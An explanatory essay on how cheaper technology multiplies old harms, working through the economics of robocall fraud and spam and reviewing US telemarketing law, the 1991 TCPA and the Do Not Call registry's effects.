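# When technology makes an old harm cheaper: robocalls, spam, homemade guns and rules for AI

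## What does it mean for technology to make an old harm cheaper?

Technology makes an old harm cheaper when it reduces the money, time, skill or risk involved in each attempt at something people already do and the law usually already forbids. Swindlers used the telephone long before software could dial numbers for them, and people barred from buying guns got them before anyone sold kits for finishing one at home. When each attempt becomes easier, one person can make thousands of attempts instead of a few. Governments then have to decide whether the old prohibition is still enough. They have faced that decision over automated phone calls, email spam and homemade guns, and now face it over fraud, impersonation, sexual images and hacking that artificial intelligence (AI) makes easier.

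A technology can also make new harms possible, and computer viruses are the usual example. In a 2013 review of cybercrime, the UK government classed viruses, hacking and attacks that flood a website with traffic as "cyber-dependent" crimes, which require a computer or a network. It used "cyber-enabled" for traditional crimes that computers increase in scale or reach. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, similarly divides threats from AI into existing threats, which expand because AI does work that used to take human labor and expertise, and new ones, which arise because AI can do tasks that were impractical for people.

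The line between old and new harms is blurry. "Impractical" often means "too expensive", so a large enough fall in cost can produce something that looks new. Whether a harm counts as old also depends on the technology in question. Hacking arrived with computers, but it was decades old by the time anyone used AI for it, and AI makes it cheaper in the same sense that automatic dialing made phone fraud cheaper.

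### What an attempt costs

The cost per attempt is the money, time and skill (his own or hired) that an offender needs for one try, plus the risk of being caught. In *Criminal law in cyberspace* (2001), the legal scholar Neal Katyal pointed out that a bank robber has to find lookouts and firepower, learn how the bank works from the inside, and split the takings among five or more people, while a computer thief may be able to work alone at a desk. Katyal called the resources that go into a crime its "perpetration cost" and treated the chance of capture separately, whereas the cost per attempt includes both. He wanted the law to push offenders toward methods that cost them more, a policy he named "cost deterrence".

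In telephone fraud, several of these costs fell at once. At an October 2012 summit on automated calls held by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, Henning Schulzrinne, then the technology chief of the US telecommunications regulator, explained that a very low success rate was no use to callers who had to pay a few dollars for the first few seconds of each call. Internet telephony removed most of that expense. It also let callers work from countries with cheap labor, outside the reach of US prosecutors, and made it easy to display a false number. In Troy University's *Robocalls make cell users fear answering the phone*, the economist Daniel Sutter stressed the lower risk of being caught. Authorities could find and fine the old telemarketing firms, which employed hundreds of people in call centers, but their successors can move because they need only a computer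 and an internet connection.

### An invented phone fraud

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fraudster takes $50 from one in every 10,000 people he calls, an average of half a cent per call. If he hires people to make the calls at 50 cents each, a million calls cost him $500,000 and bring in $5,000, so he loses $495,000. If a machine makes them at 0.2 cents each, the million calls cost $2,000 and he makes $3,000. He tells the same lie and deceives the same hundred people in both cases, but he would only bother when a machine makes the calls.

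The break-even response rate is the share of attempts that must succeed for a campaign to cover its costs. It equals the cost of one attempt divided by the revenue from one success. With human callers that is $0.50 / $50, or 1 in 100. With the machine it is $0.002 / $50, or 1 in 25,000. The fraudster's actual rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too low to cover the cost of human callers but more than enough to cover the cost of the machine.

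*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) derived the same condition for online attacks in general. Attacking everyone is profitable when the share of people who would yield a profit exceeds C / (G + C), where C is the cost of an attack and G is the net gain from a successful one. G + C is the takings before costs, so this is the same fraction as above. In Herley's example, 1% of people are worth attacking, so the net gain has to be 99 times the cost to break even. The human callers in the invented case are exactly at that point, because each call costs 50 cents and a successful one nets $49.50.

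Cost also determines who gets attacked. When attempts are expensive, an offender has to pick his targets, and he picks imperfectly. Herley worked through a case in which one person in ten is a profitable target, the gain is nine times the cost, and the attacker, comparing a random good prospect with a random bad one, can tell which is which 90% of the time. Attacking everybody would only break even. The attacker profits most by attacking about a quarter of the population, which leaves out nearly a fifth of the profitable targets. If attempts cost nothing, he has no reason to leave anyone out, and Herley thought spam came close to that case.

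We can use the same numbers to calculate what share of calls a defense must block. Suppose a phone company, or another intermediary (a business that offenders must pass through), blocks some of the calls before anyone hears them, but the fraudster still pays for them. He breaks even when the company blocks 60% of his calls, because his average revenue per call placed then falls from 0.5 cents to the 0.2 cents he pays. If the price of a call falls by another factor of ten, his profit on a million calls without blocking rises only from $3,000 to $4,800, but the company has to block 96% of the calls to eliminate it. Cheaper attempts may therefore weaken defenses more than they enrich offenders.

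This result depends heavily on the assumption about blocked calls. *Scam Robocalls* (Saunders and Frascella, 2022) reports that each phone provider along a call's route earns a fraction of a cent for every *answered* call. That makes 0.2 cents a plausible order of magnitude, though several providers may handle one call and the caller has other expenses. But if the fraudster pays nothing for blocked calls, blocking 60% of his calls cuts his profit by 60% and leaves each remaining call as profitable as before, so he can respond by placing more calls.

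The first contact is only part of what a fraud costs. Herley pointed out that somebody has to correspond at length with each person who answers a scam email, and that a thief with a stolen bank password still has to recruit people to move the money. The $50 in the invented case therefore has to be what remains after the cost of that work. Some scam operations use a great deal of labor. *I Do Intend to Deliver*, a paper from November 2026, cites an estimate by UN investigators that criminals forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked workers to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. The paper examines whether commercial AI models could now hold those conversations and still leave the scammer a profit, since the models also cost money for every exchange. AI might make these conversations cheaper, as automatic dialing did for the first contact.

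The fraudster's accounts also leave out the time lost by everyone who hangs up. If each call takes ten seconds of somebody's time, a million calls take about 2,800 hours, and he makes roughly a dollar for each hour of other people's time he wastes. Ten seconds is a plausible guess. The National Consumer Law Center's *Scam Robocalls Tables* (2022) give an average of under 20 seconds for illegal automated calls, because people hang up or let them go to voicemail, but most such calls go unanswered and take less of anyone's attention. Herley thought it reasonable to argue that mass attacks such as spam do many times more harm to the people who never fall for them than the attackers gain from those who do. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam costs other people about a hundred times what it earns spammers.

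So a business that wastes thousands of hours can depend on a very thin profit margin. An extra charge of 0.3 cents a call would end the hypothetical campaign, but a school announcing a snow day would have to pay it too. This is one form of what Katyal called the "dual-use problem," in which a measure against the harmful uses of a technology can also prevent the good ones.

### What would deter the caller

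Fraud is already a crime, and the law's usual instrument against it is the threat of punishment. The standard economic account of such threats comes from Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offense if he expects more from it than from using his time and resources in some other way. Let Y be the income from the offense, p the probability of conviction and f the fine. The offender's expected utility is then

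pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U measures how much a given income is worth to him. For someone indifferent to risk this reduces to Y − pf, the income minus the expected fine.

The machine campaign earns $3,000. If the authorities catch one campaign in a hundred, the expected penalty is 1% of the fine, so only a fine of more than $300,000, a hundred times the profit, deters the campaign. The campaign with human callers needs no fine because its costs already deter it. The offender also has to actually pay the $300,000, and Sutter noted that the FTC had collected less than a tenth of the more than $300 million in fines and consumer relief levied against robocallers. If fraudsters expect to pay a tenth of what a court orders, the order has to exceed $3 million to deter them.

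A fall in cost also lowers p, the chance of capture. Becker measured the work of police and courts roughly by the number of convictions, which is p times the number of offenses. Suppose there were once 100 campaigns a year and the authorities caught one. Cheap calling raises the number to 10,000, and the authorities, with the same staff, still catch one. The chance of capture falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the fine needed to deter a campaign rises from $300,000 to $30 million. Schulzrinne described this mismatch at the FTC's summit, saying that the offenders had something like a printing press, while the sheriff traced calls by hand, sending a subpoena to one phone company at a time.

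A legislature could raise the penalty, and Katyal thought that longer sentences might make up for a lower chance of capture. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy for society is to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely. This seems a doubtful guide to phone fraud, because someone who owns $50,000 has no more to fear from a $30 million fine than from a $300,000 one, unless prison comes with it. Becker himself cited studies of seven serious crimes in which the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offenses more than the severity of the punishment did. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, and a rare, huge fine deters such people less than a frequent, small one with the same expected cost.

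For callers abroad, p may be close to zero whatever the penalty. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in April 2026 that many scams come from places where the callers "don't bat an eye at the risk of civil enforcement", according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Warns of Rising Robocall Threat Driven by AI, Foreign Scammers*. To stop these callers, a rule has to raise their other costs or block their calls, and neither requires finding them.

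### Three cases and how they were picked

Robocalls are the case closest to the invented one. A robocall is a call that a machine dials or that plays a recorded or artificial voice. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* describes an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers with a random or sequential number generator and then dial them, though the exact meaning of this definition has long been disputed. Congress restricted robocalls in 1991, but they later returned in far greater numbers.

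Email lowered the cost of each attempt further. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *CAN-SPAM Act of 2003* (2003), a report on the bill that became the US spam law, observed that unsolicited email could reach millions of people at little to no cost to the sender, while mail providers and their customers paid to carry and filter it. The committee had also heard from a filtering company that nearly 90% of spam was untraceable to its source. Much spam, like many robocalls, was unwanted advertising rather than fraud, so only some of it was an old harm that was already illegal.

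Homemade guns fit the arithmetic of costs and response rates worst. A kit of nearly finished parts or a 3D printer lets a person with modest skill make a working gun without a background check by a licensed dealer or a serial number that police can trace. This reduces the skill and risk involved, but may not reduce the price. Someone who wants a gun also generally wants only one or two, so there is no mass campaign with a response rate to calculate. The case is useful because the rules regulated the parts and tools, while most rules on calls and email regulate the sender.

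Lawmakers added rules in all three cases, which gives us something to study but also makes the sample skewed. The cases can show a good deal about how particular rules fared, but very little about how often a cheaper harm needs a rule. A harm that became cheap and then faded, because people stopped falling for it or companies blocked it, leaves no statute to evaluate, and there may be many such harms. Herley concluded that many attacks pose no economic threat when potential victims are rare enough. He cited a suggestion by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko that so much possible harm never happens because turning online gains into goods and cash takes effort.

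## If the harm is already illegal, why add a rule?

A law against fraudulent robocalls bans something that was already a crime. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, calls this "double banning" and considers it one of the lesser mistakes that lawmakers make about new technology. Supporters of a second ban have to explain what the existing one fails to do. They usually give one of four reasons: legislators had relied on the harm being expensive to commit, enforcement cannot keep up with the volume, each loss is too small to sue over, or the sender saves money at the expense of the people he contacts. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others, and some support a change other than a new ban.

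### High cost as an unstated limit

Many things take too much work for people to bother doing, so legislators have no reason to forbid them. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, called such obstacles "latent structural constraints". They are by-products of the technology of the day, unlike a fence, which somebody puts up on purpose. One of Surden's examples is the paper court file. Court records are open to the public, and some contain Social Security numbers and financial details. To find these on paper, a person had to go to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through possibly thousands of pages. That was feasible for one case but not for collecting data on everybody, so no one needed a law against it. When courts put searchable records online, this protection disappeared without any legislator voting to remove it. Surden thought the effect was comparable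 to repealing a privacy law.

The protection that comes from a harm being expensive or laborious can disappear abruptly. Speeding penalties rise with how far a driver exceeds the limit, but the effort of searching paper files stopped nearly everyone until it suddenly stopped hardly anyone. The hypothetical phone fraud has the same kind of threshold, because the fraudster doesn't bother calling until the price falls below half a cent a call, and then he calls a million people.

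Surden was writing about conduct that was lawful but expensive, so his argument fits unsolicited advertising better than fraud. Legislators had little reason to restrict automated sales calls while salespeople had to make every call themselves. Fraud was already illegal, but legislators may have assumed that its volume would stay limited. The size of police forces and the procedures for tracing calls made sense when a swindler could talk to only one person at a time. Similarly, background checks at gun shops depend on few people being able to make a gun at home.

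All this gives legislators a reason to look at the question again, but not enough reason to act. It is hard to show that anyone relied on the old difficulty of doing harm. Surden acknowledged that the absence of a law may reflect a decision, or may just mean that the question never came up. The old difficulty also hindered legitimate work. Paper files frustrated honest researchers as much as identity thieves, so a rule that restored the old level of difficulty would throw away a real benefit. Surden advised legislators to decide openly whether the interest deserves protection and, if it does, to aim the rule at the harmful conduct more precisely than the old difficulty did.

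Kerr (2011) argues in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that US judges have made comparable adjustments to police powers for generations. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In his account, judges tighten the rules on searches when a new technology makes evidence much easier for the police to get, and loosen them when it makes evidence much harder to get. Police need a warrant to point a heat sensor at a house but not to search a car, and Kerr explains the car exception as a response to a new tool for committing crimes. He describes the threat in terms close to the cost per attempt. When new tools let criminals offend more easily, more cheaply or at less risk of capture, there will be more crime if the law and police methods stay the same.

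But when a crime becomes easier to commit, the judges Kerr describes change what the police may do rather than forbid the crime a second time. The equivalent for phone fraud might be a faster legal procedure for tracing calls. Kerr also thought that judges ignore small changes, and he advised the Supreme Court to wait until a technology and its uses have settled, because intervening early carries a high risk of error. Slobogin (2012), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objected that the theory does not easily explain many of the Court's cases. Kerr has since pointed to the Court's rulings on smartphone searches and phone-location records as proof that it has adopted the method, according to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*. Even if he is right about the judges, he never claimed that the old balance was correct, and there is no particular reason to think that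 the United States had the right amount of phone fraud in 1985.

### Many offenses and small losses

Howard Schmidt, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, said in 2012 that there is often more cybercrime than the authorities can handle, and that their ability to respond "just does not scale". *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026) quotes him as one of many people who explain the limits of enforcement this way. The deterrence calculation for the invented fraud gave the same result, since a fixed staff facing a hundred times as many campaigns catches only a hundredth of the share it caught before.

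One alternative is to hire more investigators, which may be expensive but requires a budget rather than a new rule. A small staff can sometimes handle a large number of offenses. McKenna and Hartzog point out that the right response to billions of incidents depends on whether a hundred people are responsible for them or a million. If a hundred callers place most of the calls, each arrest stops more calls than it did before dialing became cheap. Volume overwhelms the authorities when the number of offenders also rises, when new offenders quickly replace those who are caught, or when most offenders live out of reach. Copyright owners faced the first of these problems with people who copied files. The usual justification for letting them sue the suppliers of the means of copying is that they could never sue all the copiers. One could argue for rules on phone companies and other intermediaries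 in the same way.

Private lawsuits can fill some of the gaps that the police leave, but nobody sues over ten lost seconds, which are worth about 8 cents at $30 an hour. Even the hundred people who each lose $50 to the hypothetical fraudster would spend more than that on a lawyer. A legislature can create a private right of action, which lets victims sue without waiting for the government, and set a fixed sum for each violation so that suing is worth the trouble. A class action also pools small losses by covering many victims in one suit. Both devices need a defendant whom the victims can find and who has money, so they may work well against a company that advertises under its own name but are of little use against a fraudster abroad who displays a false number. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law*, law professor Julie Cohen argued more broadly that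 privacy law's reliance on individual rights claims systematically undermines effective governance.

Paul Ohm's *Regulating at Scale* (2018), which McKenna and Hartzog quote at length, criticized laws whose fixed penalties treat an actor twice as large as only twice as harmful. His examples were penalties of $10,000 for each victim of a wiretap and about $40,000 for each child whom a company monitors without a parent's consent. Ohm argued that a platform with a billion users is more than a hundred times as powerful and potentially harmful as a company with ten million, because it spreads wherever the internet reaches without dealing with local regulators and its size brings it more power, especially in AI. He also thought that people might feel more obliged to prevent a small harm to a million users out of a billion than the same harm to ten out of ten thousand, even though the rate of injury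 is the same.

Ohm had giant platforms in mind, but for a phone fraudster a proportional fine can be adequate. Suppose he clears 0.3 cents on each call and faces a fine of $1 a call. If the authorities catch one campaign in a hundred, his expected fine is one cent per call, and he gives up no matter how many calls he had planned. If they catch one in 10,000, the expected fine is a hundredth of a cent and he carries on. Deterrence therefore depends on the chance of capture, and a steeper scale of fines makes up for a low chance only if he can pay. Multiplying a fine by the number of violations could also ruin an honest company that makes one small mistake a million times. McKenna and Hartzog note that fear of unmanageable liability is also the usual justification for a doctrine in US tort law that denies compensation for many purely financial losses.

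The burden that the calls shift onto recipients seems a better reason for a new rule than any of these. Fraud law covers the $5,000 that the hypothetical fraudster steals, but not the roughly 2,800 hours that his million calls use up. Those hours are worth more than $80,000 at $30 an hour, and slightly more than the stolen money even at $2 an hour. These figures rest on a guess of ten seconds a call, but at $30 an hour the lost time would be worth more than the stolen money even if the guess were several times too high. A caller selling a genuine product would waste just as much of people's time without defrauding anyone. A rule against the calls themselves would therefore hardly duplicate fraud law, because most of the harm was never illegal.

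### More of the same harm, or a different one

McKenna and Hartzog distinguish two meanings of the claim that a harm has grown in scale. In the first, "scale is more", the total rises with the number of incidents, perhaps not in a straight line, but remains the same sort of harm. In the second, "scale is different", large numbers produce effects that small numbers do not produce at all. Vaccination is their clearest example. A population acquires herd immunity only above a certain rate of vaccination, and at 80% of that rate it does not have 80% of the immunity. They do not count every tipping point as a difference in kind. If the thousandth incident merely makes a law worthwhile, that is still a case of "scale is more".

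Unwanted calls may be a case of both. Suppose someone can't tell who is calling, and that answering a wanted call saves him a minute of trouble later, while answering an unwanted one wastes ten seconds. Answering is worthwhile as long as he gets fewer than six unwanted calls for each wanted one. Up to that point, each additional robocall wastes another ten seconds of his time. Beyond it, he stops answering, and the harm falls mainly on the people trying to reach him, such as a clinic with a test result or a school with a sick child. No single robocaller causes this, and none has a reason to hold back, even though they all need people to answer.

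McKenna and Hartzog list four ways in which scale can change a problem, and the unanswered phone fits all of them:

- The affected population can change. The clinic suffers from robocalls although it receives none.
- A new problem can emerge. A few delivery robots on a sidewalk are an annoyance, in one of their examples, but enough of them change the character of a walkable neighborhood. Enough robocalls could likewise make the telephone a poor way of reaching a stranger.
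- Large numbers can upset the original judgment about a single incident. One sales call looks too trivial for the law to notice, and so does each of the next thousand if judges consider them one at a time.
- The set of workable remedies can change. Asking a caller to stop deals with one caller but not with thousands, while blocking calls in the phone network, which would be a waste of effort for a handful, becomes worth the expense.

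The distinction matters for the choice of rule, since paying damages to every annoyed recipient would not help the clinic. But it is sometimes hard to apply. McKenna and Hartzog treat the flood of privacy notices on websites as a difference in kind, though they admit that it is in one sense just many small burdens added together. A skeptic could say the same of unanswered phones.

High volume can also reduce the need for a rule, because people and companies adapt to what has become common. Someone who never answers unknown numbers is a poor target for a phone swindler. McKenna and Hartzog give the example of electric cars, which were so quiet that regulators required them to make artificial engine noise. Once these cars are common enough, pedestrians will probably stop listening for engines, and the requirement will be less useful.

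McKenna and Hartzog favor precaution with periodic review because they fear that by the time the new effects are plain, people will depend too heavily on the technology to restrict it. Kerr drew nearly the opposite lesson about timing from the same uncertainty. The conflict is milder for an old harm than for a new one, since everybody already knows what fraud does to its victims. But nobody knows in advance how much more common the harm will become or how well people will adapt, and both take time to observe.

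### The case for leaving the law alone

Dickinson argues that robbery is wrong because it frightens the victim and takes his property, so it makes no difference whether the robber carries a sword or a 3D-printed gun. He extends this reasoning to harms that technology has multiplied, and calls new legislation on online fraud a mistake even though he grants that such fraud has proliferated in recent years. The common law of fraud covers deception in any medium, and federal and state statutes against "unfair or deceptive" practices go further because they do not require proof that the seller intended to defraud anyone.

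The best-known label for this outlook comes from *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, a 1996 essay by Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge. Easterbrook argues that although courts have decided many cases about people who sold horses or were kicked by them, a lawyer understands those cases by studying contracts and injuries and would learn little from a course on horses. Dickinson cites the essay to support teaching general principles over the law of particular technologies.

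Dickinson also thinks special rules cause harm themselves. Legislators cannot know enough to write them well. Nobody can say, for instance, whether a law against deceptive AI-generated political ads prevents more harm than it causes by discouraging parody. Large companies help shape the rules and can afford to comply with them, while smaller rivals may be unable to. When Mississippi required social-media platforms to verify users' ages, Dickinson notes, Bluesky withdrew from the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Rules also go out of date and are hard to repeal. Early elevator laws in many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. Dickinson wants lawmakers to rely on general rules, admit how little they can foresee, leave most adaptation to the courts and permit new technology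 until it demonstrably causes harm.

The burden on lawful users makes his case much stronger. Suppose a law requires written consent before any automated call. A clinic that wants to remind 5,000 patients of their appointments would have to collect and store 5,000 forms. A fraudster overseas would ignore the requirement, just as he ignores the law against fraud. Cheaper calling made the clinic's reminders affordable as well as making the fraud profitable, and the rule would take some of that benefit from the clinic while perhaps leaving the fraudster unaffected. It may also prevent useful services that nobody has thought of yet and so nobody can defend in a legislature.

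Still, the advice to leave adaptation to the courts is particularly weak when a harm costs little to inflict and is spread across many victims, because judges can adapt the law only in cases that somebody brings. If each victim loses 8 cents and the caller is out of reach, hardly anyone will sue. Dickinson's own history of product liability also suggests that trouble with enforcement can justify changing a rule. In the mid-twentieth century, US courts made manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of negligence, because injured people had such difficulty proving it. That change made sense whether or not the injuries were new. Judges made it, as Dickinson would prefer, but a legislature could act for the same reason.

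A second ban may also be easier to enforce than the first. To convict a caller of fraud, a prosecutor has to prove a lie and an intention to deceive. Under a consent rule, it may be enough to show that a machine placed the call and the recipient had not agreed to it. Dickinson cites the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow's point that precise rules take more effort to write, while broad standards such as "reasonableness" take more effort to apply. A legislature writes a rule once, but the authorities apply it in every case, so a precise rule makes more sense when there are many similar violations. Dickinson would answer that technology changes quickly, so legislators have to keep rewriting the rule. Whether a precise rule is worth the effort depends on how fast offenders can change their methods to get around its wording.

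Technology-neutral law is meant to avoid that trap. It forbids a kind of conduct whatever tool the offender uses, so a legislature might require consent for calls without describing the dialing equipment. Neutral wording helps, but Dickinson himself points to its limits. Congress tried to draft the Copyright Act of 1976 in neutral terms, yet home video recorders and digital streaming led to disputes it had not foreseen. Neutrality is also in some tension with the reason for acting, which is that a particular technology has made the harm cheap. McKenna and Hartzog mention one way around this, a rule that applies only above a certain volume. Such a rule names no technology and exempts someone who makes three annoying calls, but a determined offender can divide his calls among many accounts.

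### Four questions for any case

If the technology has only produced more of the same harm, the existing law already prohibits the right conduct and the complaint is about enforcement. If it has also begun to hurt other people in other ways, as robocalls would hurt the clinic, part of the harm may not be illegal.

When technology makes an illegal harm cheaper to commit, the harm probably becomes more common, but the lower cost doesn't prove that it has. The technology's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what offenders could already do with older tools against existing defenses. Attempts, successful offenses and money lost should be counted separately, because a good filter can keep losses down while attempts multiply.

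The right remedy depends on why existing enforcement fails. If there are too few investigators, agencies need more money, and if tracing is slow, they need better investigative powers. If intent is too hard to prove, an offense with less to prove may help. If victims have too little at stake to sue, fixed damages may help. None of these does much about an anonymous offender in a country that will not cooperate. Authorities can reach him mainly through the phone companies and other businesses he has to use.

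A new rule's burden on lawful users includes the expense of complying and the value of the lawful activity they would give up. Legislators should compare that burden with the harm the rule would actually prevent, which may be a small part of the harm that prompted it. Even a light burden is too much if offenders can simply ignore the rule.

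## Did the 1991 limits on automatic dialing and the Do Not Call list work?

Congress restricted automated calls in 1991, and in 2003 the FTC opened the national Do Not Call list for people who did not want sales calls. The evidence on both is poor, but the list seems to have greatly reduced calls from companies that sell under their own names. Neither measure did much to stop calls from fraudsters.

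### Recorded messages and cheap long distance

American businesses had sold by telephone since the 1920s, but in the 1980s two of their costs fell sharply. Long-distance rates dropped by more than 40% within a few years, and new machines could each dial as many as 1,000 numbers a day and play a recorded message, so sellers no longer had to pay anyone to talk. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Automated Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (1991), a report on the bill that became law that year, more than 180,000 solicitors used the machines to call over 7 million Americans every day. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Telephone Advertising Consumer Rights Act* (1991) also counted live calls and put the totals at 300,000 solicitors and 18 million people a day. Annual spending on telemarketing had grown from $1 billion to $60 billion in ten years.

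These figures are rough. If 180,000 solicitors called seven million people a day, each called about 39, using machines that could dial 1,000, but the House figures come to 60 for the average solicitor. Perhaps most of the machines stood idle, or the counts were wrong. The same machine figures had appeared a year earlier in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Telephone Advertising Regulation Act* (1990), so they can't show how fast automated calling was growing, but they do suggest it was common.

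The machines caused trouble that human callers did not. Many dialed blocks of numbers in sequence, reaching hospitals, fire stations and unlisted phones, and could tie up all of a business's lines at once. Some held the line after the recipient hung up, which prevented him from making a call, even in an emergency. Owners of cell phones had to pay for the calls. But a law against the machines would address only part of what annoyed people, because they disliked sales calls from humans almost as much. When the Roper Organization asked 2,000 adults in September 1990 to rate 19 annoyances, 70% found sales calls from a computer very annoying and 67% said the same of sales calls from a person.

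### Doubts about a federal law

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service, examined unsolicited calls in 1980 and 1986 and both times decided that it did not need to act. In 1991 its chairman, Alfred Sikes, told the Senate it was not clear that "sweeping Federal legislation" was required and suggested that regulators keep watching the problem. Telemarketers argued that their industry's growth proved that many people benefited from the calls. Telephone sales reached $435 billion in 1990, more than four times the 1984 figure. This growth shows that buyers gained something, but it doesn't account for the people who answered and bought nothing.

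The Direct Marketing Association, a trade group, did not oppose the Senate bill, because its members did not use automatic dialing machines. Congress was restricting a method that most large telemarketers did not use, which made the law easy to pass but limited what it could achieve.

The best argument for a federal law was that states had no authority over calls from other states. Over 40 states had restricted recorded or unsolicited sales calls, but better enforcement of those laws would not have stopped calls from outside the state. The House Energy and Commerce Committee reported that telemarketers rerouted their calls to come under the weakest rules.

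### What the 1991 law forbids

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) at the end of 1991. Its main rules, which stand in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, differ by type of phone:

- **Cell phones, pagers, emergency lines and hospital rooms.** A caller needs the recipient's prior express consent to use either an autodialer or a recorded or artificial voice.
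- **Home landlines.** A caller needs consent for a recorded or artificial voice, but may use an autodialer if a person does the talking.
- **Fax machines.** Nobody may send an unsolicited advertisement, with an exception for some existing business relationships that Congress added in 2005.

Emergency calls are exempt. The FCC may also exempt recorded calls to homes if they are not commercial, or if they contain no advertisement and do not harm privacy. In 1992 it exempted companies that had an "established business relationship" with the person they called. An inquiry about a product was enough to create one (Waller, Heidtke and Stewart, 2014, *The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991*). The FCC ended this exemption for recorded sales calls in 2012.

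The Senate bill at first required written consent. The committee dropped that requirement because people who order goods by phone may well agree during the call to receive a recorded message when their order is ready. The change spared businesses much of the paperwork that a strict consent rule would have required.

Anyone who receives an illegal call or fax can sue for their actual loss or $500, whichever is greater, and a judge may triple the award if the violation was willful or knowing. A company that makes 0.3 cents a call, like the hypothetical fraudster, would lose money if more than one call in about 167,000 led to a $500 award. Congress relied on these suits because it planned to spend very little on enforcement. Its budget office estimated that the Senate bill would cost the government $750,000 over five years, including writing the rules. Senator Ernest Hollings, the bill's sponsor,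 expected people to sue in small claims court without a lawyer.

### Why courts upheld the ban on junk faxes

Fax machines at the time printed whatever arrived. The advertiser paid for a phone call, while the recipient paid for the paper and could not use the machine until it finished printing, which could take several minutes. A member of Congress compared this to getting an advertisement in the mail with postage due.

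Advertisers challenged the ban on unwanted fax advertisements under the First Amendment, which protects commercial speech, though less strongly than political speech. They argued that an advertisement uses no more paper than any other unwanted fax. In *Destination Ventures v. FCC* (1995), a federal appeals court held that Congress could ban advertisements to stop advertisers from shifting their costs to other people, without banning every other unwanted fax. According to Waller and colleagues, the advertisers put those costs at 2 cents a page and the FCC put them at 3 to 40 cents. A trial judge in Missouri struck down the ban, but a second appeals court upheld it in 2003.

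An unwanted call takes 8 cents' worth of the recipient's time, which is within the FCC's cost range for a fax. The case for banning unsolicited sales calls still seems weaker than the case for banning junk faxes, because a person can hang up on a caller or may want what he is selling, whereas a fax has already used the paper by the time anyone reads it.

Junk faxes continued for years after the ban. The FCC received 2,200 complaints about them in 2000 and more than 47,000 in 2005, when it issued only 23 citations, the warnings that must normally come before a fine. It issued 738 citations from 2006 to 2008, and complaints fell. Waller and colleagues attribute some of the decline to this enforcement but acknowledge that the correlation does not prove it. Offices were also giving up their fax machines, which would have reduced complaints anyway.

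### The Do Not Call Registry

The 1991 law gave people little protection from live sales calls. It allowed the FCC to set up a national list of people who did not want these calls, but the FCC required each company to keep its own list. People had to ask each company that called to stop, could not check whether it had complied, and could not prevent its first call.

In 2003 the FTC created the National Do Not Call Registry, and the FCC extended its rules to companies outside the FTC's authority, such as banks and airlines. A person registers a phone number once, for free, and telemarketers must remove it from their calling lists or face a fine, initially up to $11,000 per violation. Charities, pollsters and political fundraisers were exempt. Companies could also call people who had bought something from them in the past 18 months or made an inquiry in the past three months, unless those people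 told them to stop. People registered more than 10 million numbers in the first four days and 62 million in the first year.

Two surveys provide most of the evidence on what happened next. Harris Interactive questioned nearly 3,400 adults in January 2004, three months after enforcement began. Of those who had registered, 92% reported fewer sales calls. According to American City & County's *Do Not Call Registry Is Working Finds Harris Poll*, 25% received none, 53% far fewer and 14% slightly fewer. Customer Care Alliance, a group of consultants, surveyed 850 adults between February and April. Registered people estimated that their calls had fallen by 80%, from about 30 a month to 6. People who had not registered were receiving 22 a month, according to the FTC.

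The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, was not convinced. It pointed out in *Telemarketing* (2005) that nobody had counted calls before the registry opened, so nobody could calculate the reduction. The 80% figure depended on people remembering how many calls they had received at least three months earlier. Harris had not drawn a random sample of the population, and few of the people Customer Care Alliance contacted had agreed to take part. The FTC replied that consumers, journalists and pollsters all reported the same thing, so it was reasonable to infer that the program was working.

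The FTC was probably right about the direction of the change. The comparison between 6 calls and 22 still gives a difference of 73%, and it does not depend on people's memories of how many calls they got before the registry, which may be exaggerated. It could understate the benefit to people who registered if those who received the most calls were the most eager to sign up, or overstate the overall fall in calls if telemarketers responded by calling everyone else more.

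### Did the calls go to other people?

In *Privacy and Marketing Externalities* (2015), Khim-Yong Goh, Kai-Lung Hui and Ivan Png tested whether telemarketers shifted their calls to people who had not registered. From October 1, 2003, telemarketers had to stop calling the first wave of registered numbers, those on the list by the end of August. If this only protected the people in that wave, it should have made no difference to anyone who had not yet registered. But after enforcement began, more of the others registered in places where the first wave had been larger. A first wave 1% larger was associated with 3.1% more later registrations.

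The Do Not Call list may have led telemarketers to call unregistered people more often. By this explanation, the first people to register were the least likely to buy, so the remaining numbers became more profitable to call. The extra calls then drove some of those people to register as well. Hui (2014), in *Should we set up do not call for person-to-person calls?*, concluded that such a list may help marketers, provided that they do not call the remaining people too much.

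The study measured registrations, not calls, so the extra calls are inferred. Places where many people hate sales calls would also tend to have both a large first wave of registrations and many later ones. The researchers argued that their tests ruled out individual preference and the influence of neighbors as explanations, according to a summary by HKUST (2017), Hui's university in Hong Kong. If they are right, surveys of registered people overstate how well the registry worked for the public as a whole. But the harm would be smaller than the number of diverted calls suggests, because the calls went to people who minded them less.

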